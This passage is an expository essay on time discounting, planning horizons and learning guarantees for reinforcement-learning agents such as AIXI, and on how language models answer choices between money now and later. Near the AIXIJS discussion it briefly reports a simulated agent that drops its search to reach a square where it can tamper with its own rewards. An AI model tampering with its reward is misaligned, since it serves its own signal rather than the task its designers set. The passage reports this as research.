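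Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation of switching relies on uncertainty about *when* a reward will arrive. Suppose raspberries ripen by day 2 and blackberries, worth 1.5 times as much, by day 10. Each has an 8% chance per day of ripening early, crows arrive at a rate of 10% per day, and the blackbird can watch only one bush. By their formula, the blackberries are worth 0.87 at the start and the raspberries 0.83. If nothing has ripened early by day 2, the blackberries are worth 0.95 and the raspberries 1, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. The bird is responding correctly to the fact that the blackberries did not ripen early, even though it looks impatient.

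A belief about risk can even produce the discount that Hutter advocated in 2006. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting (2022)* replaces Sozou's assumption with a more general family of beliefs, called gamma distributions, which give survival chances of

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{(1+t/\beta_0)^{\alpha_0}}.$$

If $\beta_0=1$ and the agent starts at step 1, its chance of reaching step $k$ is $k^{-\alpha_0}$. With $\alpha_0=1+\varepsilon$, these are Hutter's power weights. This gives an answer to Ahmed's question of why an agent's age should affect how much it cares about the next ten days, because every step the agent survives is evidence that it is safe. But the starting belief is very pessimistic. An agent with weights of $k^{-2}$ gives itself only a one-in-four chance of reaching step 2.

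Sozou's weights, $1/(1+kt)$, have an infinite sum over all future steps, so an agent that earns 1 at every step expects an infinite total reward, even though it is certain to die eventually. Fedus and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks that end.

They also tested a discount as a substitute for danger. Their agent chooses one of several paths. Path $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and ends in a reward of $i$, so better rewards take disproportionately longer to reach. They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no danger, then compared its estimates with the undiscounted rewards it could expect if each run had its own unknown risk of death. With $k$ = 0.05, which matched the true distribution of risks, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002. With $k$ = 0.1, twice the true value, the error was 0.493. The best geometric discount they tried had an error of 0.566.

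A discount that represents danger can therefore be wrong, and it can be corrected with data. In Atari games, which have no comparable hidden risk, agents that acted on hyperbolically discounted values did not do significantly better than similar agents that acted on geometrically discounted ones.

### Death inside AIXI

AIXI already contains something like a chance of death. Some programs in its mixture ξ eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next observations and rewards can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it would receive nothing more and take no further actions. They prove that death has the same effect on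 the agent's choices as entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0.

The range of the rewards then affects an agent's choices. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change them. But death always counts as 0, so it is the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. AIμ avoids certain death in the first case, and seeks it in the second if all its rewards are negative.

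AIXI's evidence about death is also one-sided, because it can only observe that it has survived. Its estimate of the immediate risk of death therefore falls towards 0 along the path it takes, however dangerous the environment really is. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, if it has always avoided jumping off a cliff, it may still believe that the jump would kill it.

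The risk of death therefore cannot take the place of a discount in AIXI. If it were AIXI's only reason to favour early rewards, AIXI would become more and more patient as it aged, even in a world where it had a 10% chance of dying at every step. Martin and colleagues keep an explicit discount in their formulas alongside death, and the two multiply. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action yields a reward of 1 safely, while another yields 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. For the risky action, survival halves each weight again at every step, so always choosing it is worth

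$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23.$$

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability represents death, and know of no strong argument that it matches any real danger. It may only show that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and study a rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the agent acts just as it would if the missing probability represented death.

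With other rewards, the two readings give different results. In the risky example the lowest reward is 1, so the worst continuation still yields 1 at every step. This adds another 2/3 to the value of the risky action, which rises to 4/3 and exceeds that of the safe action. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 forever, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek out the gaps in its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst continuation.

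### Whether the free parameter is gone

Legg and Hutter's definition contains no γ, but it still implies a weighting over time, which they do not mention. If an environment's total reward cannot exceed 1, at most ten steps can give a reward of 0.1 or more, and at most a thousand can give 0.001 or more. Rewards must therefore approach 0 in every environment. No environment in the class can give a reward of 0.9 at every step, although one does in Legg and Hutter's own example of two learners.

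The limit does not determine when the fading starts. One environment may give its entire reward at step 1, and another at step 1,000,000. The first counts for more because the definition gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of description, as in AIXI's mixture. A typical number near a million takes about 20 bits to describe, so an environment that gives its reward at such a step gets roughly a millionth of the weight of one that gives it at step 1. Steps with short descriptions, such as step $2^{1000}$, lose much less weight. For environments with a single reward, this is the universal discount that Hutter preferred in 2003.

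The weights also favour environments whose rewards shrink in a simple pattern. Shrinkage of exactly 10% per step has a short description. A rate with 30 arbitrary decimal digits takes about 100 more bits to describe, so it gets about $2^{-100}$ times the weight. Legg and Hutter can fairly say that nobody has to choose a discount rate. Someone must still choose the programming language used to measure description length, but their definition requires that choice anyway. However, AIXI also uses those weights as its initial beliefs, so part of what used to be a time preference has become an expectation about when rewards will come.

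Limiting the total reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent has a best policy. For example, if an agent can collect a single reward worth $1-1/t$ at step $t$, its total reward never exceeds 1, so the environment is reward-summable. But the agent can always get more by waiting another step, so without a discount, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, no policy is best.

Lattimore and Hutter require instead that, under every policy, the reward still to come shrinks to 0. If this condition is applied to each policy separately, it does not exclude the example either, because an agent that acts at step 50 receives no reward afterwards and an agent that never acts receives none at all. Their proof that a best policy exists works only if the most reward that any policy could still collect shrinks to 0, which does not happen in this environment.

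Wyeth and Hutter exclude the example by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories must have nearly equal utility if they agree for long enough. Since the agent has only finitely many possible actions and observations, continuity implies that for any positive amount, however small, there is a date after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that amount. The distant future therefore has to matter less and less, even if the designer doesn't specify a discount function.

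Uncertainty can also give an agent a best time to act. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the growing reward will always be available or will disappear after some step $n$, and gives more weight to possibilities with shorter descriptions. Waiting beyond step $t$ can gain it at most $1/t$, but its doubt that the reward will last shrinks much more slowly, because some very distant dates have short descriptions. The agent therefore acts at some finite step. AIμ knows that the reward will always be available, so without a discount it still has no best time to act.

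## Whether behaviour can tell impatience from shallow planning

An agent that takes a small reward now instead of a large one later may care less about the future, may not have looked far enough ahead, or may doubt that the large reward will arrive. Someone who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

### A choice between 4 now and 1,000 later

For *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues built a simulated environment around this kind of choice. At every step, the agent can either take a reward of 4, which returns it to the start of a path, or move along the path for no reward. Six moves in a row earn 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always moves along the path earns 33,000, and one that always takes the 4 earns 792.

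The agent is a version of AIμ that approximates the best policy by sampling possible futures. With geometric discounting, it sampled 10,000 futures before each move and looked up to 10 steps ahead. Lamont and colleagues kept these settings fixed and varied γ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| Discount | Search depth | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ up to 0.4 | 10 | Always takes the 4 | 792 |
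| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | 10 | Switches erratically | – |
| Geometric, γ from 0.6 | 10 | Always follows the path | 33,000 |
| Power, weights $k^{-1.01}$ | 7 | Follows the path only after about 100 steps | 15,412 |

The agent with γ = 0.5 wavers because of the quality of its search. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the two policies have similar values, so small search errors can tip the choice, but the values are further apart than that. If the 1,000 arrives six steps later than an immediate 4, the path is worth about 16 to this agent and an endless stream of 4s is worth 8. An agent that calculated exactly would switch to the path at a γ of about 0.44, so at 0.5 it would always follow the path.

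The agent with power weights seems to become more farsighted with age, and Lamont and colleagues interpret it that way, but the weights they print do not produce this change. At step 1, a reward of 1,000 at step 7 is worth 140, while seven rewards of 4 are worth about 10 in total, so the agent should follow the path to the larger reward from the beginning. The search may be responsible here too. The weights on rewards shrink as the agent ages, but the search's bonus for rarely tried actions does not, so an older agent may explore more widely and find a reward that a younger one missed. This is only a guess, but it would mean that a change in the search looked like a change in patience.

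Lamont and colleagues also tested sliding hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + κ × delay), with κ from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8 the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then follow the path, so it never set out. Hyperbolic weights can cause such postponement, but the reported thresholds do not fit the printed formula. A higher κ means steeper discounting, yet the agents with κ above 1.8 followed the path and those with a lower κ took the 4s. All of them should have followed the path under the printed formula. Postponement requires a κ of about 6, at which setting out now is worth 1000/37, or 27.0, and taking a 4 first is worth 4 + 1000/43, or 27.3.

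The search has to reach seven steps ahead to find the large reward. Suppose a patient agent, with γ = 0.9, searches only six steps ahead. Lamont and colleagues did not simulate this agent, but its behaviour follows from their set-up. From the start of the path it sees only zeros in that direction, so it takes the 4 every time and earns 792, as does the impatient agent with γ = 0.4 and a search of ten steps. The two would also act alike if they were placed one step along the path. The patient agent could then see the 1,000, and the impatient one would value it at 10.2, compared with 6.7 for the stream of 4s, so both would continue along the path.

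These two agents would behave differently if the large reward were 2,000. The agent with γ = 0.4 would value it at 8.2 from the start and set out for it, while the agent with the six-step search would still not find it. They differ here because geometric weights never reach 0. An agent whose weights drop to 0 after six steps would ignore a later reward of any size. If its weights within those six steps matched those of the agent with the six-step search, the two would make the same choices in every environment.

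### Many explanations for the same choices

Lamont and colleagues knew the rewards, the discount and the search settings because they chose them. Someone observing a person usually has to infer all of these at once. Economists faced part of this problem when they tried to estimate discount factors from repeated decisions, such as which phone plan to use. John Rust showed in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, that choices alone do not reveal the discount factor.

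Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set out the result for a standard model in which people choose with some randomness. In situation $x$, a person chooses option 1 with probability $p_1(x)$ and option 2 with probability $p_2(x)$. Each option has an immediate utility $u$ and leads to a future with expected value $F$. The model implies

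$$\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}=u_1(x)-u_2(x)+\gamma\,\big[F_1(x)-F_2(x)\big].$$

Economists can estimate the left side of the equation from data, but for any γ in [0, 1) they can find immediate utilities that make the right side match. For example, a person who rarely exercises may give little weight to their future health, or may give it great weight but hate exercise. Researchers therefore often assume a plausible γ, such as 0.95.

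Researchers can learn more about the discount factor from behaviour if something changes the future without changing the present. Abbring and Daljord give the example of textbooks, which students can resell. If a \$10 fall in the expected resale price reduces demand as much as an \$8 rise in today's price would, the discount factor for the period until resale is 0.8. Abbring and Daljord prove that, leaving aside values very close to 1, evidence of this kind usually narrows the discount factor to a finite list of possible values, but not always to a single one. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) narrows the possibilities through assumptions about the shape of people's payoffs.

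But the standard model assumes that people plan perfectly. If some students never think about resale, their demand will not respond to the resale price, and an economist will estimate a discount factor of 0 for them, even though they may care about next year's money as much as this year's.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of good planning. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so watching for longer can't help.

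In one of their constructions, the planner considers only the immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else. This description fits any behaviour. For example, an agent that follows Lamont and colleagues' path to the 1,000 could have no foresight and simply enjoy each step. It could also have the opposite goal and be systematically bad at pursuing it.

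Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot exclude such explanations by favouring simpler ones, as AIXI favours environments with short descriptions. Someone who can describe the policy needs only a few more lines of code to describe either the short-sighted planner or its reward function, so this explanation is close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably longer, though they argue for this only informally, as a conjecture. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. Treating impatience as either a mistake or a taste requires such an assumption.

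Some of the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows how the agent plans and discounts. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents that know their environment but may discount in ways that make their preferences change over time. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. If the agent weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay), counting delay from the current step, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. After the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

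Three agents with the same rewards and the same discount can behave differently. One that sticks to its first plan joins the gym and exercises, one that does not foresee its change of mind joins and then goes home, and one that does foresee it never joins. An agent with geometric weights and γ = 0.5 would not join either, because it values the plan at −1.5. An observer who sees someone stay away from the gym therefore can't tell whether that person is consistently impatient or foresees that they would pay and then not exercise.

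In their main results, Skalse and Abate consider an observer who knows an agent's discount function and has unlimited data on its choices, which are partly random. They show that in almost any environment that is certain to end, many reward functions fit the data equally well. Some of these would lead to different behaviour under another discount function, unless the two discount functions give the next step the same weight relative to the present. The observer therefore cannot work out from an impatient person's choices what that person would do if they were patient. Skalse and Abate also treat "bounded planning", which has the weights of a moving window, as just another discount function. This makes their mathematics more general but removes the distinction between not caring about later rewards and not looking for them.

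### Patience and intelligence in people

In a 2008 meta-analysis, Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found that people with higher scores on intelligence tests tend to discount delayed rewards less. The competence view, including Gabaix and Laibson's model of noisy forecasts, predicts this. But people with higher scores may also have more money and so less need for cash today, be more confident that the experimenter will pay, or care more about the future. A correlation cannot separate these explanations, and it does not show whether a particular person would become more patient if they could plan better.

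Researchers often measure human discounting with a questionnaire by Kris Kirby and colleagues, which offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A person's answers give an estimate of $k$ in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + $k$ × days of delay).

Kirby's team compared heroin patients with a control group. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates of $k$ as 0.025 for the patients and 0.013 for the controls. A delayed sum therefore loses half its value in 40 days for the patients and in about 77 days for the controls. A single value of $k$ accounted for 94% of the patients' answers and 96% of the controls', so the patients were not answering at random. But their steeper discounting could come from an urgent need for money, a greater risk of not being there to collect the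 delayed sum, difficulty imagining the future, or less concern for it.

### What language models choose

Researchers have given similar choices to language models. They can ask a model thousands of questions and change the wording or the amount of reasoning, which is hard to do with people. But language models learn from human writing, so a model's answer may be a prediction of what a person would say.

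*Utility Engineering* (2025) had language models choose between \$1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months. The choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve. The paper takes this as a sign that such models give considerable weight to the distant future. However, its main analysis left out models without a consistent curve, so the result does not show how often language models have a stable discount function. A good fit also doesn't show whether GPT-4o values money this way or picked up the pattern from people.

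*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using a formula that weights a reward $t$ periods away by $\beta\delta^t$, where β measures how much any delay matters and δ measures patience from one period to the next. The models were generally at the patient end of the human range or beyond it. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had a δ above 1, which means that a reward counts for more the longer it takes to arrive. The researchers conclude that these models may not be reasoning coherently. That may be right, but it relies on an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the choices would also fit a consistent agent that likes to wait.

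*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ordinary discount at all. An agent with such a discount should be more willing to wait when the later sum is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. The researchers varied both, with later sums of around \$25, \$55 and \$85. Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason at length before they answer. No discount factor describes these models' choices, so the question of whether a low one reflects a goal or a limitation hardly arises.

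The way researchers ask can also change the result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and estimated a $k$ of 0.0025, which makes it about five times as patient as the human controls. They then adjusted the later sum in each question until the model changed its answer. This gave a median $k$ of 0.018, which makes the model slightly less patient than the controls.

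In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing the prompt shifted models' choices. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. An instruction like this could change what a model tries to achieve, how far ahead it looks, or only which kind of person it imitates.

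Rios-Sialer and colleagues also designed a test whose results patience alone cannot explain. They offered 30 models \$20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, between \$100,000 and \$500,000, in ten years. Many of the prompts set a deadline. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, the larger sum arrives too late to count, so even a perfectly patient agent should take the \$20,000. A later version of the small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the larger sum about half the time. It nearly always chose whichever option came first in the prompt, so it was not weighing them. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost always chose the \$20,000.

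A wrong answer on this test is clearly a failure of competence, but a right answer is harder to interpret. The Claude models switched abruptly to the larger sum when the deadline reached ten years, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that they were following a crude rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. But a model that checked which sum would arrive in time would also switch at ten years. If the researchers moved the larger payment to year seven, only a model that checked would switch at seven years. They have better evidence of shallow reasoning in the smaller Claude models, whose choices at deadlines of 20 and 50 years depended on the order of the options, while Claude Opus 4.7 remained stable at those deadlines.

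### Adding computation or information

A more informative test is to give the agent more computation or information, keep everything else fixed, and see whether its impatience goes away. In Lamont and colleagues' environment, the agent with γ = 0.9 and a six-step search would start to follow the path if it searched seven steps ahead. With enough samples, its total would rise from 792 to 33,000. The agent with γ = 0.4 would still take the 4s however deep it searched.

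This test can even separate agents that make the same choices in every environment. With a deeper search, the agent that searched only six steps ahead would begin to pursue more distant rewards. The agent whose weights drop to 0 after six steps would see those rewards too but still ignore them.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, varied only the agent's computation in a simulated 10-by-10 maze where one square dispensed rewards. The agent was AIμ, so it knew where that square was, but it never got there when it could sample only very few futures before each move. In another simulation, an agent that had to learn about the maze could plan at most six steps ahead. While looking for the dispenser, it came within six steps of a square that would let it tamper with its own rewards, and it immediately gave up the search and headed for that square. An observer could easily have thought that its goal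 had changed.

If impatience disappears when an agent gets more computation, that is good evidence that the agent was not planning far enough ahead. If it persists, the result is less clear, because the agent may need even more computation. In Lamont and colleagues' environment, for example, extending a search from four steps to six would not change the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also has to compare agents of the same age, since an agent with quadratic weights becomes more patient over time even without more computation.

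Extra information can test other explanations in the same way. If an agent starts to wait once it learns that the later reward is certain, it was probably responding to risk. But a planner given a low guidance factor because data was scarce, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, will keep acting impatiently even with more data until an engineer raises the factor.

All these tests work only if the help does not change the agent's goal. This is easy to ensure in Lamont and colleagues' program, where search depth and discount are separate settings. It is harder with people, because a lesson on compound interest may change what someone wants as well as what they know. Comparing a small language model with a larger one has the same problem, since the two differ in much more than computing power.

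*EconEvals* (2025) comes closer to a fair test for language models. It measures a model's patience with choices between money now and more money later. It then presents similar choices with a stated interest rate and a single clear objective, so each has a right answer. A third score measures whether the model's choices are consistent. If a model takes the early money in the first task but answers correctly in the second, it can do the necessary arithmetic, so inability does not explain its impatience, though it may still fail to do the arithmetic when nobody prompts it to.

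Another way to add computation is to let a model reason step by step before it answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried this with two Qwen3 models and got opposite results. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model would change its answer on 26 of the 27 questions if the later sum changed enough. With reasoning, it did so on only 10, mostly because it kept choosing the immediate money as the later sum grew. It chose \$31 today over \$620 in a week, for example, and mentioned the immediate access to money. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised the number of questions on which the answer would change from 8 to 12.

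It is doubtful whether this reasoning amounted to deeper planning. When asked to answer as a heroin patient, the smaller model wrote that it would prefer \$14 today but then chose the later payment. It also gave almost the same argument for taking \$47 today whether the later sum was \$924 or \$925, but chose the immediate money when the later sum was \$924 and the later money when it was \$925. If a model's written reasoning does not determine its answer, making it write more does not test whether it was planning too shallowly.

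Rios-Sialer and colleagues also added a pattern of numbers, which they had found to be associated with long-term choices, to a model's internal activity. At one setting, this multiplied the odds that the model would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. The intervention shows that the pattern affects the choice, but not whether it makes the model care more about later outcomes or consider them more fully.

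## Whether intelligence can be ranked, or learning guaranteed, without fixing a discount

If patience is part of an agent's goal, we should be able to say how intelligent the agent is without knowing how it weighs early rewards against late ones. We can check this against two parts of the theory around AIXI, the formal rankings of agents and the theorems about which agents eventually learn to act well in an unknown environment.

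### Hutter's ranking of policies

In 2003 Hutter defined an order relation on policies. A policy $p$ is at least as intelligent as a policy $p'$ if it has at least as high an expected reward after every possible history:

$$p\succeq p'\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad V^{p}_{k,m_k}(h)\;\ge\;V^{p'}_{k,m_k}(h)\quad\text{for every step }k\text{ and every history }h.$$

Here $V$ is the total reward that the mixture ξ predicts from step $k$ to step $m_k$. If a policy would never have produced the history $h$, it still takes over from that point in the comparison. AIXI ranks highest by construction, since it chooses whatever ξ predicts will yield the most reward. Hutter describes the relation as "free of any parameters (except $m_k$)".

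The top-ranked agent under each horizon function is the version of AIXI that uses that function, so changing the horizon can change which policy ranks highest. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, resting earns more in the next cycle and climbing earns more over two. Once an agent knows how the slide works, the top-ranked policy therefore rests if the horizon covers one cycle ($m_k=k$) and climbs if it covers two ($m_k=k+1$).

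If we removed $m_k$ by requiring $p$ to do at least as well as $p'$ under every horizon, there would be no top-ranked policy, because the best policy for one step rests on the slide and the best policy for two steps climbs. Even with a fixed horizon, many pairs of policies are unranked, for example when one does better after histories that lead to chess and the other after histories that lead to driving. Hutter himself asks how useful the relation is for ordering policies of intermediate intelligence.

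### Two learners

Legg and Hutter's quick learner, which earns 0.9 at every step, and their explorer, which earns 0.2 for 80 steps and then 1.0, show which comparisons need a discount. Under geometric weights, the explorer's value at the start is

$$0.2\,(1-\gamma^{80})+1.0\,\gamma^{80}=0.2+0.8\,\gamma^{80}.$$

The explorer's value is more than 0.9 only if $\gamma^{80}$ is more than 7/8, which requires γ above about 0.9983. It is 0.56 with γ = 0.99 and 0.94 with γ = 0.999.

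Some comparisons don't depend on the discount. If another explorer needs only 60 steps to reach the same 1.0, it is never behind the slower explorer, so it does at least as well under every discount.

When weights never increase from one step to the next, we can compare two streams of rewards by their running totals. One stream is at least as good as the other under all such weights if and only if its running total is never lower. This is because any such list of weights is a mixture of fixed lifetimes. For example, the weights 3, 2, 1 are the sum of a one-step, a two-step and a three-step lifetime. The quick learner has the higher running total until step 640 and the explorer has it afterwards, so neither is at least as good as the other under all such weights.

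Getting the same rewards sooner is therefore better under every declining discount. If one agent learns more slowly than another but ends up doing better, which of them ranks higher can depend on the discount.

Legg and Hutter wanted a ranking that covers every pair of agents, so they gave each policy π a single score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The sum runs over reward-summable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is π's expected total reward in environment μ, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest description of μ. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all others. A simple agent that records which actions have produced the most reward and usually repeats them scores higher.

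This score has no discount parameter, but the fading rewards in these environments already favour some times over others.

### What a guarantee of learning can promise

An agent that starts out ignorant of its environment cannot match one that knows it from the first step. Hutter illustrates this with two environments in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The environments differ only in which action leads to which reward, so every deterministic policy gets 0 forever in one of them.

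A useful guarantee therefore has to forgive mistakes that the agent cannot undo. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare an agent at each step with the best policy *from its present situation*. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the two values at step $t$, both measured by the agent's own discount weights. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

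$$\delta_t\to0,$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the differences tends to 0:

$$\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_n}{n}\to0.$$

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. An agent stuck with a reward of 0 forever counts as optimal under both definitions, because no policy could do better from there.

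These definitions are only interesting for agents that always care about some later step, because an agent with a fixed lifetime has no infinite future over which the differences could shrink.

### Why no deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount weights are computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate.

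For example, suppose γ = 0.95, going up always gives a reward of 1/2, and going down always gives 0. If the agent goes down six times in a row, about 26% of its remaining discount weight falls on rewards of 0, so its value at the start of the run is at most 0.37 instead of 0.5. The value of a strongly optimal policy must converge to 0.5, so after some step $T$ the policy never goes down six times in a row.

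A second environment is identical except that six consecutive moves down after step $T$ unlock a reward of 1 for every further move down. The agent never makes those six moves, so it sees the same rewards in both environments. In the second one it gets at most 0.5, although unlocking the larger reward would be worth about 0.74, and this difference never disappears.

For other discounts, the run must be long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining weight. The weights must be computable so that a program for the second environment can calculate this length.

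Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no *computable* deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount. If a program can compute the agent's next action, another program can implement an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent then gets a reward of 0 at every step, although 1 was always available.

### Why exploration costs more when the horizon grows

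Whether an incomputable policy can be weakly optimal depends on the discount. Some incomputable policy is weakly optimal under geometric weights, but no deterministic one is under Hutter's quadratic weights, $1/(k(k+1))$.

In the proof for quadratic weights, going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives slightly less, say 1/4. Suppose the agent explores by going down from step 1,000 to step 2,000. At every step from 1,000 to 1,500, the rest of this run holds at least a quarter of the remaining weight, so the agent's value is at least 1/16 below the best possible. This shortfall lasts for about 500 of the first 2,000 steps, so it lowers the agent's average value over the 2,000 steps by at least 1/64.

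A run from step 1,000,000 to step 2,000,000 lowers the average by the same amount. If the agent makes such runs again and again, its average never settles at 1/2, so a weakly optimal policy must eventually stop making them. Lattimore and Hutter then add an environment in which a sufficiently late run of this kind unlocks a reward of 1. At the start of the run, the plan to unlock it is worth

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac58,$$

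because half of the remaining weight falls within the run and half after it. The agent never finds out and gets at most 1/2.

An agent with γ = 0.95 loses much less value by exploring. At any age, 99% of its remaining discount weight lies within the next 90 steps, so a 90-step experiment has little effect on the agent's value at steps more than 90 before the experiment begins. The experiment noticeably lowers the agent's value at fewer than 200 steps, whether the agent is 1,000 or 1,000,000 steps old. If the agent leaves longer and longer gaps between experiments, their effect on its average value shrinks to 0.

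Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy for geometric weights goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments, takes the first one that fits its history, and usually does what would be best there. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps. With natural logarithms, it explores for about 100 of its first million steps on average. The bursts slowly get longer, so they eventually cover any fixed effective horizon. If the agent's model is wrong in a way that matters, some burst will almost certainly contain the actions that reveal the mistake.

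Lattimore and Hutter expect the positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age. They expect the negative result to extend to computable discounts whose horizons grow at least in proportion to age, which would include Hutter's other power weights and the near-harmonic ones. They left a full classification of discounts open.

Removing the discount does not help either. Lattimore and Hutter point out that their negative results still hold for an agent that adds up rewards in reward-summable environments, but their positive result does not.

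### When an agent decides not to find out

The weakly optimal policy for geometric weights is not AIXI, which explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. A choice between two slot machines shows how the two policies can differ. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5. The agent believes the other has a 2% chance of always paying 1 and a 98% chance of never paying anything, and trying it once would reveal which is true.

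With γ = 0.95, a test is worth 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.486, which is less than the 0.5 from staying with the known machine. The agent therefore doesn't test, and because it learns nothing, the calculation is the same at every later step. If the other machine does pay 1, the agent gets only half the possible reward forever. By its own weights, it is neither strongly nor weakly optimal.

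A more patient agent, with γ above about 0.98, would test the machine immediately. But for every γ below 1, testing isn't worthwhile if the chance that the machine is good is low enough. The threshold is about 4.8% for γ = 0.95, 1% for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999.

Quadratic weights remove this problem. A single step makes up a smaller share of the remaining weight as the agent ages, so the test eventually becomes worthwhile. With a 2% chance of a good machine, the agent's best plan is to wait until about step 96 and then run the test.

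AIXI can stop exploring for similar reasons. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly optimal in all computable environments, although Hutter had expected it to be asymptotically optimal in every environment of interest. Orseau's result also applies to any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter summarise his proof as showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, even though people usually assume that Bayesian agents strike the right balance between exploring and using what they know. The failure matters most for discounts such as the geometric one, where other policies succeed.

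Lattimore and Hutter believe that AIXI would become weakly optimal if someone added bursts of exploration. But AIXI already maximises expected discounted reward by its own beliefs, so it would expect those bursts to reduce that reward. In the example with two machines, the agent with γ = 0.95 expects a test to lower its value by about 0.015. Anyone who calls the exploring agent the better learner is therefore judging it by something other than the expected reward that AIXI maximises.

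### Agents with stronger guarantees

An agent that randomises can be strongly optimal for some discounts. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one such agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. With probability 1, its value approaches that of the best policy in every computable environment, including those that behave randomly.

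Inq usually does what AIXI would do, but sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan for learning as much as possible within a given number of steps. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step. It makes a new random choice at every step instead of committing to the whole expedition. If it did commit, its value would drop sharply each time a long expedition began, much as in the proof that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal.

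Given its starting beliefs, Inq has only a finite amount to learn about which environment it is in. As it learns, the information it expects to gain from every expedition shrinks to 0, and so does its tendency to explore. By then it can predict the results of any plan over any fixed number of steps.

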